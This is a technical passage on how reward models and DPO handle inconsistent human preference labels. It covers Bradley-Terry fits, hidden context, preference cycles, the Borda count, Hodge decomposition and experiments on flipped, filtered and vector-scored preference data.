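Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. The total penalty is smallest when the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, which means a score gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. If nine had chosen A, the gap would be 2.20, and if five had, it would be zero. Contradictory labels therefore shrink the gap, but the model can still fit them. Unanimous labels are harder to fit because a larger gap always lowers the penalty, so no gap is best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, solve this by adding a small penalty for large scores.

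The effect on the chatbot also depends on how far the developer lets training change it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard result. The best chatbot writes each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / β),

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If the original wrote A and B equally often, a gap of 0.85 makes the new one write A 70% of the time when β is 1, but more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. The taste of a 30% minority can therefore almost disappear from the output even though the score gap matches the labels exactly.

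A gap of 0.85 is a sensible result if the contradictions come from random error or near-indifference. Siththaranjan and colleagues model how much an annotator likes an answer as the answer's average value plus a random part. If the random parts are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by average value, given enough data. But the gap measures how reliably people choose A, which may not reflect how much better A is. If everyone prefers A but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time, the gap is 0.85 whether A is slightly better or far better.

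Position bias also does limited damage if the order of the answers is random. Suppose 40% of labels go to whichever answer came first, and the other 60% all favor A. The position-driven labels split evenly, so A still comes out ahead, with 80% of all labels instead of 100%. Errors caused by an answer's wording don't cancel out this way, however many labels the company collects.

### Groups with opposite preferences

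The same 70–30 split could come from two groups, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator was, which instructions they followed, and any random mistakes.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot that advises high school students on college applications. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points from this information, while the other 80% lose 1 point. Including the information is then better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so including it scores 1.39 lower than omitting it.

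If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average effect would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be better. The labels would be the same, so no training method could distinguish the two cases from them alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't always reveal how options rank by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to annotators whose choices are partly random.

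The average benefit isn't obviously the right target, though. Using it means treating one person's points as comparable with another's and giving the most influence to people with the strongest feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether or not it is the right target, a developer who reads the scores as average benefits will sometimes be wrong. In a related criticism, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over people with different preferences gives inaccurate rewards for individual subgroups.

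Richer labels, such as full rankings, can distinguish populations that pairwise labels can't. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) for the argument that pairwise labels can mix groups together so that they can't be separated without more information. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. If each annotator ranked all three answers, the divided population would produce only two rankings, while people choosing at random would produce all six.

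A cheaper option is to record which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use two labels from each annotator to estimate how much preferences vary between people, then approximately correct the training objective for that variation.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. So no set of scores can make A the favorite against B, B the favorite against C, and C the favorite against A.

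Liu, Long and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the majority verdicts contain no ties or cycles, some set of scores agrees with all of them. But a Bradley-Terry fit doesn't always find such scores, as an example below shows.

When a cycle is perfectly balanced, the three scores are equal. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A leaves the data unchanged, so the best scores must also stay the same, which is possible only if all three are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a cycle with 90% wins or for annotators who tossed coins. The average penalty is 0.69 per label in all three cases, so the fit can't distinguish a strong cycle from complete indifference.

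Real cycles are rarely balanced. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, with 100 comparisons per pair. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C.

| Comparison | Win rate in the data | Win rate the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 53% |
| B against C | 70% | 53% |
| A against C | 40% | 57% |

These scores follow from a simple condition. Each win pulls an answer's score up and each loss pulls it down, and the pulls balance when the predicted number of wins equals the actual number. A has 70 + 40 = 110 wins, B has 100 and C has 90. If A scores s, B scores 0 and C scores −s, the condition for A is

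1/(1 + exp(−s)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2s)) = 1.10,

which gives s = 0.13. The model's error is about 17 percentage points on every pair. It has to be the same size on each, because an underestimate of A's wins against B must be balanced by an equal overestimate of A's wins against C.

When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the answer with more total wins gets the higher score. Suppose A had more wins than B but a score no higher. The model would then predict at least as many wins for B as for A, which is impossible because its predicted wins match the actual wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any number of answers and for labels with hidden context. They show that the scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each candidate a voter ranks lower.

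The Borda count can put the wrong answer first even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. A beats both of the others more often than not, but with 100 comparisons per pair, A has 112 wins and B has 118. The fit ranks B first because B beats C by more than A does.

Scoring by total wins also lets annotators manipulate the result. Someone who wants A to finish ahead of B can vote for C over B, even if they prefer B to C, because this takes a win away from B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

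In the unbalanced cycle, a chatbot trained to fully maximize the score will always write A, although people prefer C to A 60% of the time. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu, Long and colleagues analyze as an alternative, replaces the score with a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Two copies of the chatbot then compete to write the preferred answer. With these win rates, the best strategy is to write A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. No answer beats that mixture more than half the time. The method represents the cycle correctly, but it treats a cycle caused by labeling errors the same way as a real one.

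### The effect of which pairs were collected

The order depends on how often each pair is compared, as it does on a leaderboard. The next table uses the same three win rates, but one pair has ten times as many comparisons as each of the others.

| Pair with ten times as many comparisons | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | A, B, C |
| A and B | 0.44 | −0.30 | −0.14 | A, C, B |
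| B and C | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.44 | B, A, C |
| A and C | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | C, B, A |

Any of the three answers can come first, depending on which pair the company happened to collect the most labels for. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

In practice, developers often get the answers by sampling from a chatbot, so some kinds of answer appear more often than others. If μ(y) is the share of samples that are answer y, the fitted order follows each answer's average win rate against whatever else was sampled. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes this average for an answer x as

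½ μ(x) + Σ μ(y) P(x beats y),

where the sum covers all the other answers and the ½ covers comparisons of x with another copy of itself. With equal shares in the unbalanced cycle, A has the highest average. If C makes up 60% of the samples and A and B 20% each, the averages are 48% for A, 58% for B and 48% for C. B now leads because it's good at beating the most common answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, with the change in an answer's log-probability as the score. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, this implied score follows the same average win rate.

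They also give an example without a cycle, in which two equally large groups judge three answers. The second answer beats the first 50.2% to 49.8%. Raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% puts the first answer on top, even though the third is nobody's favorite. The first answer beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52% of the time, so extra comparisons with the third help the first. A change this small is enough because the top two answers are almost tied.

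Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about electric cars. The top-ranked reply depended on how often each reply would be sampled. But the participants were describing their own plans, not judging answers, and the researchers inferred each political group's preferences from how often its members gave each reply. The result therefore shows that realistic proportions can produce a reversal, but not how often reversals occur in chatbot data.

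### Separating the orderable part from the circular part

A developer can measure how much of the data a set of scores leaves out by splitting the pairwise results into a part that fits a ranking and a part made up of cycles. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this with a Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry.

It first converts the win rates to log-odds. In the unbalanced cycle, these are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. If they were differences between scores, they would add up to zero around the circle, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Instead they add up to 2.10. Dividing that total equally among the three pairs gives each pair a circular part of 0.70, and the rest of each pair's log-odds is the orderable part.

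| Comparison | Log-odds | Orderable part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |
| Sum of squares | 1.60 | 0.13 | 1.47 |

The orderable part corresponds to scores of 0.15, 0 and −0.15. These differ slightly from the Bradley-Terry scores because this method minimizes squared errors in the log-odds instead of the usual penalty. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning their pair-by-pair products sum to zero, so their sums of squares add up to the total sum of squares. The circular part accounts for 1.47 of that 1.60 total, or 92%.

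Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. If it's small, the ranking explains most of the data, and if it's large, no ranking does. With more items, they can also see where the inconsistency lies. People may disagree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them might prefer the second group of foods to the first. The ranking of the groups would then be reliable even though the order within each group was not. If some pairs are missing, the method can find longer loops that contain no complete triple.

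The circular share measures how far the data depart from any set of scores, not how often they contain cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 55%, there is no cycle, but the circular share is 50%, because scores that match the first two rates would have A beating C 84% of the time. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) makes the same distinction. When the orderable part spaces three items evenly, a cycle appears only if the circular part is more than twice the gap between neighbors. A cyclic triple always has a circular share above one third, so a lower share rules out a cycle, but a higher share doesn't prove one.

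The share also does not measure how strong a cycle is. If three answers form a circle in which each beats the next 51% of the time, the circular share is 100%, even though people can hardly tell the answers apart. The share is only informative alongside the size of the circular part, which is 0.04 in this case and 0.70 in the unbalanced cycle.

Sampling error inflates the circular share. According to a formula that Singh and Davidov cite, K items have K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and an order takes only K − 1 independent numbers to describe. The remaining (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 dimensions describe the circular part. If all the items are equally good and the results are pure noise of equal size on every pair, the noise spreads evenly over all the dimensions, so the expected circular share is (K − 2)/K. That is 33% for three items, 80% for ten and 98% for a hundred. A leaderboard could therefore have a high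 circular share without any real cycles.

Whether chance could plausibly explain the circular part depends on the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons per pair, the circular part of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten per pair, the standard error is 0.39, and the same win rates would be only weak evidence of a circular part.

When each pair has only one label, the log-odds are infinite and the calculation fails. Jiang and colleagues also allow a simpler scale that counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1. On this scale, even a consistent ranking of three answers, A over B over C, has a circular share of 11%, because A's margin over C is the same as its margin over B. Shares computed on different scales therefore aren't comparable.

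*The Network HHD* (Strang, 2020) studies when to expect a large circular part. In a model where competitors' traits are drawn at random, the results fit a single ranking better when a competitor's performance against one opponent predicts its performance against another. For example, if an accurate answer tends to beat every kind of rival, one score per answer will describe most of the results. The circular part grows when outcomes depend more on the particular pair being compared.

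### When a neural network assigns the scores

The calculations so far assume that each answer has its own freely chosen score and is compared repeatedly. A reward model usually sees each answer only once, so its scores depend on what it learns from other prompts.

Most contradictions in a reward model's training data are between similar pairs, not identical ones. Suppose ten similar prompts each have a formal answer and a chatty one, and annotators chose the formal answer for seven of them. A network that treats the prompts alike will learn to score the formal answers about 0.85 higher. A large network can instead pick up small differences between the prompts and fit all ten labels, including any mistaken ones. The score gaps can then keep growing as training continues, because no single pair has conflicting labels. The result depends on the size of the network, the length of training and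 any penalty on large scores.

Cycles can also be spread over several prompts. Annotators might prefer brief answers to friendly ones on some prompts, friendly answers to thorough ones on others, and thorough answers to brief ones on the rest. With two answers per prompt, the data contain no cyclic triple, and the Hodge decomposition would find no circular part within any prompt. But a network that gives each style the same score on every prompt cannot fit all three preferences, and the style it scores highest depends on which comparisons are most common, as in the unbalanced cycle. It can fit all three by scoring a style differently on different prompts. That is correct if people really want brief answers to some questions and thorough answers to others, but if the labels were errors, the network has memorized them.

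The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that scores follow average win rates doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that the training method can assign any score to each answer and is trained on pairs drawn uniformly at random. They tested the result on an artificial problem in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value, and any other option was worth either twice its value or nothing, with equal probability. Option 1 is worth more on average than option 0.79, but 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons and 1 wins only 55%, because the size of a win doesn't count. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates.

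In a second experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained language-model reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which contains pairs of answers. For half of the pairs, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion the annotator used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether reward models scored harmful answers above safe ones on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often the models scored the more helpful answer higher on harmless prompts.

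| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, average used | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, low end used | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model trained on both kinds of label judged helpfulness almost as well as the one trained only on helpfulness labels, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. These figures describe the reward models' scores, and the researchers didn't use the models to train a chatbot.

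The last two rows show the proposed remedy, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, so using the low end penalizes it. Compared with a single score, this roughly halved the jailbreak figure but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. A version that describes the range with a mean and a variance reduced the jailbreak figure only to 20.3%.

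The ranges also showed that the combined data mixed different criteria. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for both together. In this case, the researchers already knew the hidden criterion. In other datasets, a wide range could come from disagreement between annotators or from one annotator's random errors, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

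## Training experiments: what inconsistent labels do to reward models

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't fit all of its labels when they conflict. How much this harms the trained model depends on how the errors are spread over the data, so researchers have trained models on deliberately corrupted labels and on cleaned ones. Others have replaced the single score with a model that can represent preference cycles.

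### Flipping labels on purpose

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and trained chatbots on the resulting data with DPO. GPT-4 had labeled the first dataset, UltraFeedback. In the second, HH_Golden, the chosen answers are much easier to tell from the rejected ones. They did not flip any of the test labels.

The researchers measured how often the trained model's implied score favored the chosen answer in a test pair (accuracy). They also had an AI judge compare the chatbot's answers with those it gave before DPO (win rate). These results are for standard DPO on Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters:

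| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

The researchers used a formula to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as answer length, then flipped the label of every pair whose probability was at least 80%. They tuned the formula so that the intended share of pairs reached that threshold. An annotator who followed this rule would always give the same verdict on the same pair, so the experiment simulates systematic bias better than it simulates people changing their minds.

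The HH_Golden accuracies suggest that the model learned the rule. A model that reproduced every wrong label would be right on 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the test pairs, and the actual accuracies are all within four points of those figures.

Random flips should do less damage, because they shrink the score gap without changing its direction. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels to estimate the preference between two closely matched answers as accurately. Xu, Ye and colleagues didn't test the same number of random flips, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the pattern.

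The win rates are harder to explain. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels left accuracy at 93.5% but cut the win rate from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%. A rule that depends on length might train a chatbot to write answers that are too long or too short, and measuring accuracy on existing answers wouldn't reveal this. Xu, Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which reported that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce the win rate by 30%.

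### Estimating which labels are wrong

Xu, Ye and colleagues' own method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p before any flip, the probability of seeing that label is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

FA-DPO uses this probability, ε, in the training penalty, which gives surprising labels less weight. If the model gives a label a 10% chance, standard DPO adjusts towards that label with a weight of 0.9, while FA-DPO with ε at 0.2 uses a weight of 0.21. When ε is above one half, FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite label.

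On HH_Golden, FA-DPO kept accuracy above 98% and the win rate above 78% at every flip rate tested. With 40% of labels flipped, two earlier methods that assume the same flip rate for every pair had accuracies of 61% and 57%, about the same as standard DPO. FA-DPO also helped a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with standard DPO.

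The test suits FA-DPO, because the method estimates flips with the same type of formula that created them, though it uses only the lengths of the answers. Tests without added flips are more relevant to real data. In such a test on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate stayed at about 67%.

### Reversing labels that a model disputes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for errors already present in human labels. They trained a reward model on all the labels in a dataset, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

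They trained chatbots with DPO on the original and the edited labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each chatbot's answers with the starting model's. They also trained chatbots on labels from GPT-4o.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |

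With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The improvement on TL;DR could therefore be due to chance, but the one on HH-RLHF is too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

The procedure is circular, because the reward model was trained on the same labels it was then used to correct. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer formal answers to a certain kind of prompt. The model learns to score formal answers higher, and the procedure reverses the other 30% of the labels, so the edited data show unanimous agreement. Some of the reversed labels may have been mistakes, but others may have recorded what a minority wanted. If every pair split annotators 75–25, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would fail to match a quarter of the labels, even if nobody had made a mistake.

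Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues take the higher win rates as a sign that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But more uniform labels also produce larger score gaps, which push the chatbot further from the starting model, and that alone might help it win more often against that model. A developer could test this by training on the original labels with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Finding out how many of the reversed labels were mistakes would require the original annotators to judge a sample of those pairs again.

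The edited labels also served as the correct answers in the paper's main experiments. RLTHF is a method for reducing human labeling. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, a reward model trained on those labels identifies the doubtful ones, and people label some of these. The paper reports that human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Both the "human" labels and the test labels came from the edited dataset, so 89.6% measures agreement with judgments that another reward model had already changed.

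The researchers also ran the procedure for five rounds with no human labels, starting from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%, possibly because the reward model also learned the AI judge's repeated mistakes.

### Checking labels with people and tools

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed some verdicts on harmful prompts, but they didn't test whether removing them improves a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of filtering when they built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, and they collected new human judgments to guide the filtering.

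Annotators first checked a sample of pairs. AI judges then labeled similar pairs, using the annotators' verdicts as examples. Each round focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They filtered the much larger remaining pool automatically, using both the current reward model and one trained only on the pairs that people had checked.

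On an early version of the data with 16 million pairs, this filtering mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not produce a better model. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the parts of the process separately during the first round. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. They then varied how much help the annotators had:

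| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

Each group of annotations covered a different subset of the data. Before annotation, models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points could be due to differences between the subsets. The 3.2-point gain with tools is much larger, which suggests that many of the bad labels came from missing information, a problem that repeating the question wouldn't reveal.

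The filters evaluated each pair separately, so the gains are good evidence that checking labels helps but don't show whether removing cycles does.

### Removing cyclic verdicts from a judge's training data

Yu and colleagues used preference cycles to filter training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 chatbots and used its verdicts to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, as a judge. For each question, they found the clusters of answers linked in a loop by wins and ties, ranked the answers in each cluster by number of wins, and kept only the verdicts that agreed with that ranking. This left about 80% of the data.

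This filter also removes verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. Qwen2.5-Max judged every pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the pair has two contradictory records, and the filter can keep at most one. If this happened for 40% of the pairs, dropping one record from each would delete 20% of the data without removing any true cycles.

Yu and colleagues compared their filter with random removal of 20% of the data. Averaged over five sets of questions, 59.9% of answers fell into inconsistent clusters when the judge trained on all the data, 60.1% when it trained on a random 80%, and 46.7% when it trained on the filtered data. The improvement therefore depended on which verdicts the researchers removed, but it could come from removing order effects, cycles or both. Testing a separate filter for each would show which mattered.

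The trained judges' agreement with people rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, with gains between zero and 1.2 percentage points depending on the training set. The human data covered about 650 questions, so a single agreement rate has a standard error of nearly two points. Comparing the two judges is more precise because they answered the same questions, but a gain of 0.6 points is still weak evidence of better judgment. The researchers compared filtering with random removal only on consistency, not agreement with people, so even this small gain might not come from which verdicts they removed.

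### Removing cycles while the chatbot trains

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who measured how many prompts contain a cycle, also developed a training method called topological consensus rewards. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. A fast approximate algorithm then looks for a ranking that contradicts as few verdicts as possible, and discards the verdicts that conflict with it. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

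The researchers trained two chatbots on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They compared the method with several other ways of calculating rewards, including Elo ratings.

| Overall score on Arena-Hard | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| Best alternative reward | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Topological consensus rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

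Both leads over the best alternative are within the stated error ranges. For each chatbot, the method also scored highest on five of the paper's seven measures, but some of the measures overlap, so the five results are not all independent.

On prompts without a cycle, the method discards nothing, and the reward is wins minus losses. When the researchers tested judges on sets of four answers, 5% to 9% of prompts had a cycle, depending on the judge. With sets of that size, the method would change the reward on only a small share of prompts, so a large effect on the chatbot would be surprising. Larger sets contain cycles more often.

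It's also unclear whether discarding a verdict to break a cycle improves the reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A plain count gives A, B and C one point each and D minus three. If the algorithm discards C's win over A, the rewards become 2, 1, 0 and −3. But nothing in these verdicts shows that C's win was the mistake, and discarding either of the other two verdicts in the cycle would put B or C first. The plain count reflects that uncertainty better because it gives A, B and C equal rewards. With more answers, the other comparisons can sometimes help identify the wrong verdict.

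Liu, Zhang and colleagues' method targets cycles more directly than the other filters do. The most informative comparison would be with plain win counts from the same verdicts, with separate results for prompts that had a cycle.

### Giving each answer several numbers

Instead of removing cycles, a developer can train a model that represents them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduce the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers, or vector, in place of a single score. In the simplest version, answer A gets two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and answer B gets b₁ and b₂. The log-odds that A beats B are

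a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second number is 1 for every answer, this becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer's two numbers can also be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. The log-odds that A beats B then equal the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. If three arrows of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. The model can therefore represent the balanced 70% cycle for which a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

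Longer vectors sum several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for k answers, giving each answer a vector of 2k numbers is enough to represent any set of pairwise log-odds.

Other models can represent cycles by taking two answers together as input and predicting the winner, but this requires a separate calculation for every pair. Comparing 100 answers takes 4,950 calculations, even if each pair appears in only one order. The General Preference Model converts each answer into a vector once, then combines the vectors with simple arithmetic. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the model can't have a position bias of its own. It can still learn one from biased labels if the training data include the order in which annotators saw the answers and that order wasn't random.

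Like the pairwise models used in Nash learning, the General Preference Model can also fit cycles that come from labeling mistakes.

### Constructed cycles and ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on a dataset of cyclic preferences, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback, so the labels originally came from GPT-4 rather than people.

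GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback numerically, and ratings on a single scale can't form a cycle. One way to construct a cycle is to compare each pair of answers on a different criterion. The result shows that the vector model can learn cycles when the data contains them, but not that people's overall preferences between chatbot answers are cyclic.

The paper also reports that the model consistently outperformed Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. It is more cautious about chatbots trained with the model, saying, based on AlpacaEval results, that the approach "may improve" existing training methods.

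Real preference cycles in the test data can't explain a gain on RewardBench, because each test item is one pair of answers with one label, and a perfect model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right. Cycles in the training data might still matter.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, their scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently improve. They also compared reward models based on Gemma-2-27B and found that variants with modified training formulas or designs had lower average scores than the original. They caution that this may not apply to other models, but their own much larger gains came from better data with the standard Bradley-Terry formula.

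### Whether cycles explain the gains

Cycles only slightly limit how accurate a single score can be. Suppose each prompt has three answers and 5% of the triples are real cycles, the upper end of the rates for individual AI judges. A single score must get at least one of the three pairs wrong in each cycle, but it could still be right on 98.3% of all pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' image data, a single score could match 98% of the majority verdicts despite the cycles, but their best model predicted only about 61% of verdicts, so most of its errors must have other causes.

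A vector model could still do better for several reasons. One is that it has more parameters, although the increase can be tiny. If a language model represents each answer internally with 4,096 values, producing a single score takes 4,096 additional weights and producing a vector of eight numbers takes 32,768, in a model with billions of weights. The change in how the model combines those numbers seems more likely to matter than the extra weights.

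A vector can also represent several criteria separately. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the weights depend on the prompt, so accuracy might count for more on a factual question and creativity for more on a story. This could help even when the preferences contain no cycles, since a weighted sum of accuracy and creativity gives each answer to a prompt a single score, and ranking answers by a single score can't produce a cycle.

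The vector model can also fit win rates that have a consistent order but don't match the Bradley-Terry formula, like those between related chatbots on Chatbot Arena. But more flexible models that could represent cycles barely improved predictions of Arena votes.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train three models on the same labels, starting from the same language model:

- an ordinary reward model with one score
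- a model that calculates several numbers, with weights that depend on the prompt, but adds them up to one score
- the General Preference Model, with the same number of values per answer

The test data would need at least three answers per prompt, with people judging every pair several times. Researchers could then identify the triples of answers in which a cycle recurs and those with a stable order.

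| Cause of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More parameters or better handling of criteria | The second and third models improve by similar amounts |
| Real cycles | Only the third model improves, mainly on recurring cycles |
| Win rates with an order that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula | Only the third model improves, including its predicted percentages on ordered triples |

A further comparison could test whether the second and third models did better because they inferred hidden criteria or because they had more parameters. If annotators recorded which criterion mattered most to them, the researchers could include it in the input for all three models. The advantage should then shrink if it came from inferring criteria and remain if it came from the extra parameters.
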